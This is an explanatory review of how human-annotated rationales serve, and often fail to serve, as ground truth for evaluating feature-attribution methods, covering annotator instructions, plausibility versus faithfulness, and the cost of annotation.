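# Human ground-truth explanations for evaluating feature attribution

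## What feature attribution is and what would count as its ground truth

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes one input to a trained model and gives each feature of that input a score for its contribution to one output. A feature can be a word in a text, a pixel or patch in an image, or a column in a table. The scores for one input together form an attribution map. If a model classes a film review as positive, the map has one score for each word of the review. For images, the map is usually shown as a heat map laid over the picture.

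Dozens of such methods exist, and most belong to a few families. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) took the derivative of a class's score with respect to every pixel, so the top pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. Occlusion methods cover part of the input and record how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) did this by sliding a grey square across photographs. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), removes random subsets of words or image patches, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights become the scores.

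These procedures can give very different maps for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran six methods on a classifier of news stories and compared the eleven top-ranked words from each pair of methods. Most pairs put fewer than one in ten of these words at the same rank. On images, the pixel rankings from two gradient-based methods had almost no correlation (0.001), but LIME and a related method reached a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches of an image. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had run into conflicting explanations at work. A separate study showed practitioners such conflicts. In 86% of their answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025)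 describes the same inconsistency for language models and warns that users may either adopt a method without weighing the risks or reject the methods altogether.

A single reference answer can't always settle a conflict between two attribution maps, because the methods may measure different things. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on data that followed a rule they had written. One feature in the rule adds its own value to the outcome, and that value averages 2. If the network has learned the rule perfectly, three methods give different but correct scores when the feature equals 2. The gradient is 1, because raising the feature by one unit raises the outcome by one unit. A method that measures contribution against a baseline of zero returns 2, and one that measures it against the average case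 returns 0.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance through its own assumptions. With text generators, one must also choose what to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) keeps the model, prompt, generated text and attribution method the same, and gets different maps depending on whether it explains the next word alone or the influence of the prompt. A reference answer is therefore useful for evaluating a method only to the extent that both answer the same question.

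### Three things called ground truth

In machine learning, "ground truth" ordinarily means the correct answers against which one checks a system's output. For attribution the phrase covers three different sets of features:

- the features that determine the label in the world, such as whatever it is about an animal that makes it a wolf;
- the features that the model used to reach its prediction, whether or not they have anything to do with wolves;
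- the features that people mark when someone asks them for the evidence. Such a set of marks is a human annotation, and on text the usual word for it is a rationale.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the process that generates the data from the model's behaviour, and judges attribution methods against the model's behaviour. By this standard, a method should report a spurious feature if the model relies on it.

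Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier for which the three differ. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the frame and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

This classifier called a husky in the snow a wolf, and it used the snow to do so. A person asked to mark the evidence would presumably mark the dog, since its body shows its breed. Judging attribution maps by how well they match the person's marks would therefore favor a map that wrongly highlights the dog over one that correctly shows the model used the snow.

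Even the person's marks do not exactly match the facts about the animal. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) compares attribution maps with human annotations, which for everyday photographs are rectangles around the object. A rectangle around a dog includes whatever lies between its legs and treats the tail as equal to the face. Evidence outside the rectangle can also be good evidence. In two of the paper's examples, the map misses the rectangle. One map falls on the tracks around an electric locomotive, which the model correctly recognises, and the other falls on snow in a photograph that the model wrongly classifies as an arctic fox.

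The husky study also shows why a map that differs from human annotations can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The maps were useful because they highlighted the snow, which an annotator looking for huskies would have left unmarked.

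This classifier was deliberately bad, and 27 students is a small sample, so the case shows that the three sets can differ, but not how often they do. The weakness still exists. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, describe correlations between objects and their backgrounds as an important source of bias in CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that link images with text. However, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which masks coherent regions of an image and measures the change in CLIP's predictions, attributes only a small fraction of CLIP's errors to the background. This is reassuring about accuracy but less so about attribution, because a count of errors leaves out cases like the locomotive, where a model may rely on the surroundings and still get the answer right.

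### Plausibility and faithfulness

The two standard ways of judging an explanation are based on two of the three sets. Comparing an explanation with human annotations measures its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people regard as the evidence. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model used. Measuring faithfulness requires some access to the model's behaviour, and the features a model used are rarely known unless researchers created the ground truth by building evidence into the data or the model.

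In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that many authors conflate plausibility with faithfulness, which they consider dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge gets a convincing but false account of how the model reached its prediction. This may be the worst outcome, since an implausible explanation would at least have put the judge on guard. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short of the model itself is an approximation, so every method would eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

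Looking at the map does not settle which property it has. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sets out the possibilities. If a map for the husky photograph highlights the animal, either the model used the animal and the method reported this correctly, or the model used the snow and the method is wrong. If the map highlights the snow, either the model is flawed and the method has exposed the flaw, or the model is fine and the method is wrong. A person who judges by plausibility will trust the first map and distrust the second, and will be right about both the model and the method in only one of the four cases.

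A set of marked features is sufficient if it alone is enough to reach the label or prediction. It is comprehensive if it includes all the supporting evidence, so that the remaining features no longer support the label or prediction. In the review "clever script, superb cast", the word "superb" is sufficient for a positive label but not comprehensive, because "clever" still supports that label when "superb" is removed.

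*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) applies the terms "sufficient" and "comprehensive" to both human annotations and explanations of a model, but tests them differently. A human annotation is sufficient if the marked text supports the label, and comprehensive if no support lies outside that text. An explanation of a model is sufficient if the model's confidence holds when it is given only the top-scoring words, and comprehensive if its confidence falls when those words are removed. A set of features can pass the test for human annotations and fail the test for model explanations, or the reverse. For example, suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky "wolf" because of the snow in the background. If the dog is moved onto a plain dark background, a person can still name the animal, but the classifier no longer has the snow that supported its label.

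### Where human marks came from

Rationales are older than the attribution methods described above, and researchers first collected them to train text classifiers on fewer examples. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed that annotators highlight the reasons for their labels, since anyone who reads a film review to decide whether it is positive already has to find some. One author did this for 1,800 reviews, marking an average of between eight and nine phrases per review.

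Zaidan and colleagues made several contrast copies of each review, each with one rationale deleted, and trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about any of the copies. The idea is that a review missing a piece of its evidence should look a little less positive, or a little less negative, than the whole. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

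In a side experiment in the same paper, Zaidan and colleagues deleted all the rationales from the training reviews and trained an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. Its accuracy fell, which suggests that the annotator had found much of the useful evidence. Accuracy was even lower when they trained a classifier on the rationales alone. The comparison puts this second classifier at somewhat of a disadvantage, since the test reviews were complete and mostly made up of the kind of text it had never seen. Even so, the unmarked text clearly carried evidence about the label, so a model that uses words no annotator highlighted is not necessarily making a mistake.

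Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, later used human annotations to evaluate a model's rationales rather than to train the model. They trained it to select its own rationales, which had to be short and sufficient for the prediction without the rest of the text. They then compared its selections with sentences that people had annotated.

Human rationales need to be more complete for evaluating attribution methods than for training classifiers. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything. This does little harm in training, since a classifier can learn from whichever rationales it gets. But when the rationales serve as ground truth, a method is penalized for finding a phrase that the annotator skipped. DeYoung and colleagues reused the film reviews for their benchmark and paid for a second, exhaustive round of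 annotation on part of the collection.

### A worked example

An invented review, "the plot drags but the acting is superb", shows what such a comparison involves. Its label is positive, and three annotators have marked the words they take as evidence for that label. Annotator A marks only "superb", B marks "acting" and "superb", and C marks the whole closing phrase. Two attribution methods, P and Q, have scored each of the eight words for one model's positive prediction. As is usual in practice, we don't know which words the model used.

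| Word | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | | | | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| plot | | | | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| drags | | | | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| but | | | | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| the | | | | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| acting | | marked | marked | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| is | | | marked | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| superb | marked | marked | marked | 0.60 | 0.32 |

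## What annotators are asked to mark

The three annotators of the invented review marked one, two and three words, but they may agree completely about the review. Annotator A may have marked only the word that determines the label, and C may have marked the whole favourable remark. Both choices would follow an instruction to "mark the important words".

Researchers have given annotators many different instructions. A table hosted by Utrecht University lists about 30 datasets with human explanations and includes the instructions for most of them. For one set of film reviews, annotators highlighted text that would give someone a reason to see the film. For political blog posts, they ticked the regions that "give away" the writer's bias. For newspaper comments, they picked a limited number of words, and a word counted as important if masking it would make the writer's position harder to classify.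 These instructions differ in whose judgement the marks explain, what makes a word worth marking, and how much evidence is enough.

Readers often cannot tell exactly what annotators were asked to mark. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed datasets of human explanations and found that papers typically summarise their instructions instead of printing them. Some marks now used as rationales were also first collected for another purpose. In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the marked sentences were originally used to confirm that each question required more than one sentence. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, crowd workers rated the sentiment of separate phrases from film reviews. Other researchers later merged the phrases whose rating matched the review's label and used the result as a rationale.

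### Whose judgement the marks explain

Researchers typically give annotators the correct label and ask for the evidence that supports it, as Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard observe in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023). This keeps the labels uniform, but annotators then have to justify a label that someone else chose. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) caution that such marks suggest how people explain a decision they were given, not how they would make it. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, if an annotator is unsure about the label, the explanation is no more than a hypothesis and may only be a guess.

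Jakobsen and colleagues instead let annotators choose a label and then mark the evidence for their own choice. They reasoned that people make mistakes when they explain other people's decisions, and that annotators from different backgrounds may read the same text differently. But people who choose different labels will mark different evidence, so they compared rationales only on items where all annotators chose the same label. Each item had six annotators, one from each of six demographic groups. All six agreed on 209 of 480 sentences from product and service reviews, 152 of 263 sentences from film reviews and 161 of 500 common-sense questions.

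The order of marking and labelling can also vary. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators checked claims against five pieces of evidence, marking words in the evidence before choosing a label for the claim. Marking first may capture what readers notice while undecided, whereas marking after labelling encourages them to pick evidence for the label they chose.

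In either order, annotators usually leave evidence against the chosen label unmarked. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, asked some participants to label film reviews and then mark evidence for both sides. Depending on the instructions, the median participant marked 10.3% to 12.9% of the words in support of the chosen label and 3.5% to 4.8% in support of the opposite one. In the invented review, "drags" counts against the chosen label. None of the three annotators marked it, but method P gives it the second-highest score. Some gradient methods score a word by the size of its effect, whatever the direction. If P works this way, it may score "drags" correctly and still lose points for it.

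Researchers can also ask what people expect a model to use. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) studied this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second text follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. It used a dataset whose contributors wrote sentences meant to fool a model. Contributors who succeeded also wrote why the correct label was right and why they thought the model had got it wrong.

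Prasad and colleagues turned each explanation into word marks by marking the input words that also appeared in it, except very common ones such as "the". They then correlated these marks with attribution scores for eight models. The scores for the smaller version of BERT, an early language model, matched best. Their correlation was 0.21 higher with marks from the right explanation than with marks from an explanation of another example. Across three families of models, this difference averaged 0.17 for the smaller versions and 0.11 for the larger ones, though the larger ones were more accurate.

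The resulting marks are an imperfect record of what people expect. The explanations mix reasons why the label is correct with reasons why the model failed, and the word matching does not separate them. It also assumes that contributors had models in general in mind, rather than the particular one they were trying to fool. Prasad and colleagues considered asking people directly which word, if blanked out, would change the model's prediction most, but decided that most non-experts would find the question too hard to answer well.

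### Why this label and not another

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) starts from a theory that human explanations answer the question "why P, rather than Q?", even when the question asked is only "why P?" The event P is called the fact and the alternative Q the foil. For example, someone who explains why a firm hired one applicant may be thinking of another it turned down. If nobody states the foil, the explainer and the listener may each assume a different one.

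The same ambiguity affects images. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and the broader "Why dog?" Fur texture helps separate a husky from a shih-tzu, but it does not explain why the animal is a dog and not a cat. An annotator who draws a rectangle around the whole animal gives the same answer to all three questions.

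Eberle and colleagues tested how a stated foil changes what people mark. They took 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations and asked annotators either why the text describes the person as, say, a surgeon, or why it describes the person as a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography for each question and had to mark all the words that answered it.

Annotators marked eight words on average without a foil and four with one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil, presumably because a physician has a medical degree too. Otherwise the foil had little effect on which words they chose. Annotators with different questions agreed about as well as those with the same question. Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between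 annotators with different questions, kappa ranged from 0.4 for physicians, whose biographies often lack words that indicate the occupation, to 0.73 for dentists, whose biographies contain many.

From this, Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast. But they thought the question with a foil was harder to understand, so for that version they ran a pilot and excluded annotators who agreed poorly with the rest. The shorter annotations may therefore be due to this selection as well as to the foil.

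A foil should matter less when there are only two labels, because asking "why positive?" already means asking "why not negative?" For a sentiment classifier, attribution maps with and without a foil agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.99).

### Seven instructions for the same texts

*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) tests how much the wording of instructions matters by varying the instructions for the same texts. Chiang and Lee chose 100 items each from SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative, and CoS-E, which contains common-sense questions with five possible answers. For CoS-E, annotators marked words in the question. They picked items with correct, unambiguous labels and showed annotators the label. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, annotated each item under each instruction.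 All had passed a screening, because unscreened workers had often produced poor annotations.

Four of the seven instructions were vague. Annotators had to mark either "words" or "parts" of the text that either supported the label or were critical for predicting it. Under a fifth instruction, they had to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label. The last two repeated the request for parts that support the label and added four example annotations. One set of examples marked only the few most telling words, and the other marked whole phrases.

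The table shows the average share of words that annotators marked, and how well two attribution methods agreed with the annotations on SST-2, measured by Cohen's kappa. Gradient uses the plain gradient, while Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from an empty baseline to the actual text.

| Instruction | Share marked, SST-2 | Share marked, CoS-E | Gradient, SST-2 | Integrated Gradients, SST-2 |
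|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the label | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting the label | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support the label | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting the label | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Words whose removal would lower confidence | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Parts that support the label, with short examples | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
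| Parts that support the label, with phrase examples | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

On SST-2, annotators who saw the phrase examples marked more than twice as many words as those who applied the removal test. Filler words such as "the" and "is" made up 28% of their marks, compared with 10% under the removal test. Swapping "words" for "parts", or "support" for "critical", had no consistent effect. The removal test also produced the highest agreement among annotators. Example annotations did not raise agreement, which surprised Chiang and Lee.

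Each method marked as many words as the three annotators had marked on average, and its score was its best match with any one of them. Gradient's score barely changed across the instructions given to annotators, but Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.34 to 0.47. It ranked first of the five methods under the removal test and third with the phrase examples. Adding those examples to the plain request to mark supporting parts was enough to reverse the order of the two methods. Integrated Gradients beat Gradient by 0.42 to 0.39 without the examples and lost by 0.34 to 0.41 with them. With only 100 sentences, a gap of 0.03 means little, but a range of 0.13 for a single method is harder to dismiss.

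Some of this range may come from the scoring rather than from which words people chose. A method marks as many words as the annotators did, so short annotations test only its top few words, while long ones also test its middle ranks. A method that finds the key word but orders the rest badly will do better against short annotations.

The removal test closely resembles occlusion, but the two can give different results because annotators report a change in their own confidence, while occlusion measures a change in the model's. Occlusion reached its highest score, 0.34, both under this instruction and when annotators marked parts that support the label. All three gradient methods in the study scored higher under the removal instruction.

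Most of the SST-2 patterns did not recur on CoS-E. The removal test again produced the shortest annotations, but asking for words critical for predicting the answer produced the longest. Gradient scored higher than Integrated Gradients under every instruction, with scores of 0.55 to 0.61 against 0.29 to 0.36. Annotators also agreed with each other more than they did on SST-2. Chiang and Lee suggest that this is because the questions are shorter and because people differ less in common sense than in taste in films. They also suspect that the attribution methods could extract little useful information from the model, since its accuracy was only 48.5%, compared with 91.2% on SST-2.

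Sullivan and colleagues found that wording had even less effect. They gave each of 119 people one of six instructions for marking the same ten film reviews. One instruction was to mark the most important words and phrases, another was to mark all those that suggested the label, and a third added a target of 10% to 20% of the words. The median share of words marked ranged from 8.7% to 13.4% across the instructions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Individuals varied much more. Under one of the instructions, a quarter of participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

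The interface had a larger effect than the wording. When participants could drag the cursor across several words at once, the median participant marked 14.2% of the text. When they had to click each word separately, the median was 5.7%, or 4.5% if they were also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". People who could drag tended to mark "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click tended to mark "worst movie", or just "worst" if asked for words.

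The two studies' results are compatible. Neither found a consistent effect from replacing one general phrase with another. The large shifts in Chiang and Lee's data came from the removal test and the choice of examples, and none of Sullivan and colleagues' six instructions included the removal test. Sullivan and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect, since they had results from only 18 people per instruction.

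### Enough evidence or all of it

Most instructions lead annotators to mark text that is short and sufficient, but not comprehensive. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. An annotator who marks only "extraordinarily horrendous" has done nothing wrong, but has left out the refusal, which also sounds negative.

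Repeated words cause problems. Suppose a review contains "great" twice and the annotator marks it once. That mark justifies a positive label, but a model may rely on the other "great", or on both. An attribution map that highlights the unmarked one loses points, even though the two words are the same evidence. The single mark also fails as a test of what the model used, because if someone deletes the marked "great", the model can still use the other one, and its confidence may hardly change.

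Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore require human marks to be sufficient, because insufficient marks do not explain the label. Marks can be valid without being comprehensive, but researchers need comprehensive marks to compare with a method designed to find all the evidence. Otherwise, the marks and the method's output will differ by design.

Few datasets meet that condition. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, surveyed the field and found very little work that explicitly asks annotators to mark all the supporting text. More typical instructions ask for highlights that are "short and coherent, yet sufficient", or for the sentences most useful for the decision. The opposite mismatch can also occur. If annotators mark every supporting sentence and a method returns only its top three, the method will miss most of the human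 annotation, however good its choices are.

Researchers can't reliably guess afterwards which kind of marks a dataset contains. DeYoung and colleagues regarded the rationales in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, as comprehensive, but another group expected them not to be. Both groups regarded the rationales in e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, as comprehensive, but Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree because, for contradictory sentence pairs, annotators only had to highlight at least one piece of evidence.

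The surest remedy is to annotate the documents again. Besides the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues collected new, comprehensive annotations for 125 documents from a medical evidence dataset and 199 from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, which let them measure how much of the evidence a model's rationale recovers. But annotators may leave evidence out even when asked to mark all of it. In Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, people told to select "ALL" the words and phrases did not mark significantly more than people told to select the most important ones.

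Sufficiency is easier to check. For *PALRACE* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, annotators could mark at most five words per passage. At least a week later, they tried to answer the questions from passages with every letter of the unmarked words replaced by "z". Each annotator saw some passages they had marked and some a partner had marked. The partner's passages are the stricter test because people may remember the ones they worked on. The five-word limit makes the key words stand out, but the marks can be comprehensive only where five words cover all the evidence.

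### Labels with nothing to mark

Some labels are correct because something is missing. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a dataset in which annotators highlighted personal attacks in online comments. When a comment contains no attack, annotators have nothing to highlight as the reason for the label "no attack". An attribution method still scores every word in such a comment, but there is no sensible human annotation to compare the scores with.

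Neutral sentence pairs in natural language inference raise the same difficulty. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the second describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The pair is neutral because the first sentence does not mention whether the man is running. The annotator marked words about running on the sidewalk, but someone who saw only those words could not conclude that the pair is neutral. For neutral pairs, e-SNLI had annotators highlight words only in the second sentence. The highlights were an intermediate step towards a written explanation, which can state what is missing. When Carton and colleagues tested human rationales on models, the rationales for no-attack comments and neutral pairs were among the least sufficient.

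Researchers have usually left such labels out. Jakobsen and colleagues dropped sentences with a neutral sentiment label from their data, calling rationales for them "ill-defined". They still let annotators judge any remaining sentence neutral, so that nobody had to invent evidence for a sentiment they did not see. For HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset in Utrecht University's table, annotators marked words only in posts that most of them had judged hateful or offensive.

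In other cases the evidence is present but too spread out to highlight. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention the task of identifying who wrote a text. Software can do this from small differences in how often writers use particular function words or letter sequences, but a reader could not mark any single "of" or "the" as evidence.

Common-sense questions are a borderline case. In one CoS-E item, the question is where you would find the most leaves, and the answer is a forest. Jakobsen and colleagues saw that annotators asked for "evidence" might look for proof that forests have more leaves than fields, which the question does not contain. They therefore adopted Chiang and Lee's removal test for this dataset. Their annotators marked 33% of the words, compared with 20% in Chiang and Lee's study, but Jakobsen and colleagues also used harder questions and let people choose their own answers. Even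 so, a precise instruction evidently does not determine how much people mark.

### Designing the task

Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to run a pilot before collecting explanations, to learn how people naturally explain the task. Their advice concerns written explanations, but a pilot would be just as useful for highlighting, since it could reveal labels that annotators cannot support with marks. They also recommend teaching annotators the underlying task and testing them on it. A second group of annotators can then correct the first group's explanations, which should reduce the influence of any one person's habits.

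Ideally, the same person provides the label and the marks. Where this is impossible, researchers can at least ask annotators whether they agree with the label. Researchers should publish the exact instructions or the interface itself, along with a list of the constraints that annotators worked under. For each constraint, they should state whether a valid explanation requires it or whether it only makes evaluation easier, as comprehensiveness does.

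Later studies have followed parts of this advice. Jakobsen and colleagues collected labels and marks from the same people and printed their instructions in full. The annotators in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* also supplied both labels and marks. Eberle and colleagues asked one question with a foil and one without. They printed the guidelines for both and ran a pilot with five examples for the one with a foil. However, their annotators had to explain labels that came with the data. Wiegreffe and Marasović had also called for the use of a foil, and Eberle and colleagues describe their dataset as the first language dataset with human annotations of both kinds.

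Despite these studies, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that instructions still varied greatly across the work they surveyed, and they urge researchers to be cautious about treating human rationales as a gold standard. They think anyone who does so should first establish why those rationales deserve that status and for what purpose, because annotators who mark every reason for a decision under one set of instructions may not do so under another.

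## Who annotates, what it costs and why data are scarce

Precise instructions don't help if annotators don't read them. Chiang and Lee measured how often this happens before comparing their seven instructions. They opened the marking task to Mechanical Turk workers with different approval rates (the share of a worker's past tasks that employers had accepted) and warned them that annotations with no words marked would be rejected. Even so, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations from workers with approval rates above 80% came back empty, compared with about 1.7% from workers with rates above 95%.

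Some workers left the annotation empty, which is easy to spot, but others marked only the first word of the text, marked mostly filler words and punctuation, or missed obviously important words. Chiang and Lee found work like this at every approval level, and also among workers with the "Master" qualification, which Mechanical Turk grants for consistent success with many employers.

Working time did not separate good workers from bad ones either. Chiang and Lee expected each item to take about 40 seconds. On CoS-E, workers above 80% averaged 22 seconds and those above 95% averaged 52, but on SST-2 the averages were 71 and 30 seconds. About a third of the 80% group on SST-2 finished in under 30 seconds, and another third took more than 90. Chiang and Lee eventually selected their workers by hand.

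Careless marks lower scores overall. Random ones also make good and bad attribution methods harder to tell apart, and systematic ones, such as always marking the first word, can favour a method that happens to have the same bias. Readers of a published dataset often cannot check for either problem. Chiang and Lee found information about the annotators for only three of the seven datasets in ERASER, the collection that DeYoung and colleagues assembled.

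### What a document costs

DeYoung and colleagues paid for new, exhaustive annotations for only those three datasets, and recorded what they paid. For film reviews, they hired two fluent English speakers through the freelancing website Upwork and compared their marks on six reviews with the researchers' own. For the BoolQ passages, they used Mechanical Turk and admitted only workers from five English-speaking countries with more than 10,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 98%. For Evidence Inference, a set of full-length articles about clinical trials, they hired four medical professionals who had passed a pilot of three documents.

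The last two columns of the table work out what 1,000 documents with three annotators each would take at the same rates.

| Documents | Annotators | Minutes per annotation | Pay per annotation | Pay per hour | Cost of 3,000 annotations | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Tested freelancers | 5 | $0.71 | $8.50 | $2,125 | 250 |
| BoolQ | Screened crowd workers | 21 | $1.50 | $4.29 | $4,500 | 1,050 |
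| Evidence Inference | Medical professionals | 31 | $13.00 | $25.16 | $39,000 | 1,550 |

The expert version would take one person about 39 forty-hour weeks and cost 39,000 dollars, not counting recruitment, pilots, platform fees or rework. DeYoung and colleagues instead paid roughly 1,600 dollars to have 125 of the medical articles annotated once each.

The BoolQ figure is too low to use for planning. DeYoung and colleagues say they underpaid workers unintentionally because they had not expected each annotation to take 21 minutes. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers 15 dollars an hour to rate answers to common-sense questions. At that rate, the 3,000 BoolQ annotations would cost 15,750 dollars instead of 4,500, so a good part of the apparent saving from crowd work came from underpaying people.

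### What a single expert misses

DeYoung and colleagues thought one annotator per medical article was enough because the annotators were experts. They expected experts to agree closely, but they could not measure agreement without a second set of annotations.

In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) studied clinical coding, in which someone reads a patient's hospital records and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases. They gave annotators 150 discharge summaries that already had codes assigned, and paid them £10 per document to highlight all the text that supported each code. One annotator, with a bachelor's degree in medicine, marked all 150. A second, with a master's degree, marked some of the codes in 13 of them as a check.

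Li and colleagues scored the overlap with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of one annotator's marks that the other also made with the reverse share. F1 was 0.53 for individual words and 0.32 for passages, which had to have exactly the same boundaries to match. For words, the second annotator marked 80% of what the first had marked, but the first marked only 44% of what the second had. The first annotator, who produced nearly the whole dataset, therefore seems to have been accurate but to have left out much of what the second accepted as evidence.

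Thirteen documents are too few to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the dataset has more marked passages per code than MDACE, the earlier collection it was meant to improve on. MDACE's annotators marked 14 passages per document for about 12 codes, or little more than one passage per code. The new dataset has 36 passages per document for about 15 codes. Li and colleagues say their budget limited them to 150 summaries, which cover 989 of the 7,942 codes in the hospital database they used.

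### Marks as a by-product

Expert annotation costs less when the experts are already reading the documents for another reason. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) obtained 99,125 rationales this way for *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*. Software used by American cancer registries assigns codes to pathology reports, and specialists review about a tenth of the reports that it codes with enough confidence. When a specialist disagrees with the software's first choice, they enter the correct diagnosis and highlight the text that supports it. The highlights are evidence for where in the body the cancer began, and average about 14 words in reports of nearly 600.

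This collection has several hundred times as many documents as Li and colleagues could afford, but it is not a representative sample. Specialists highlighted text only where they thought the software had got the diagnosis wrong, so confusing reports are probably overrepresented. They also needed only enough evidence to justify the correction, rather than all the evidence in the report.

Metzner and colleagues tested whether the rationales would improve a classifier. They trained a model on about 87,000 reports, then added either 96,679 rationales as extra training examples or the same number of labelled reports. For the simpler of their two models, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8% with the rationales and to 90.3% with the reports. They advise anyone who mainly wants accuracy to label more reports instead.

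Zaidan and colleagues first collected rationales because they made a small training set more useful. That reason is weaker where labelled documents are plentiful, which helps explain why rationales are scarce. People who need them only to evaluate explanations have to pay for them separately. The extra cost may sometimes be modest. DeYoung and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking annotators to justify their labels added little effort, presumably because they had already read the text. But an annotator who can label a 1,500-word passage after finding one decisive sentence still has to read the rest if all the supporting evidence must be marked.

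### The stock of data

Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 datasets of human explanations in 2021. Most contain written explanations or chains of facts, which cannot be compared directly with attribution scores for words. Their table of highlight datasets has 24 entries, some of them versions of the same dataset. Crowd workers alone produced 15 of the entries. Experts contributed to six, three of which are versions of Evidence Inference. The other three cover scientific claims, translation and human rights law.

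The size of a dataset is a poor guide to how many people annotated it. In e-SNLI, each worker wrote 860 explanations on average. In one version of CoS-E, the sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 different questions, nearly 5% of the total. Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single annotator was probably responsible. Workers on both datasets had to highlight words before writing their explanations, so whoever entered that sentence presumably supplied highlights too.

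A small pool of annotators is most problematic when researchers train a model on the annotations and test it on more annotations from the same people, because the model can score well by learning those people's habits. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend using many annotators and checking that no one produced too large a share of the data.

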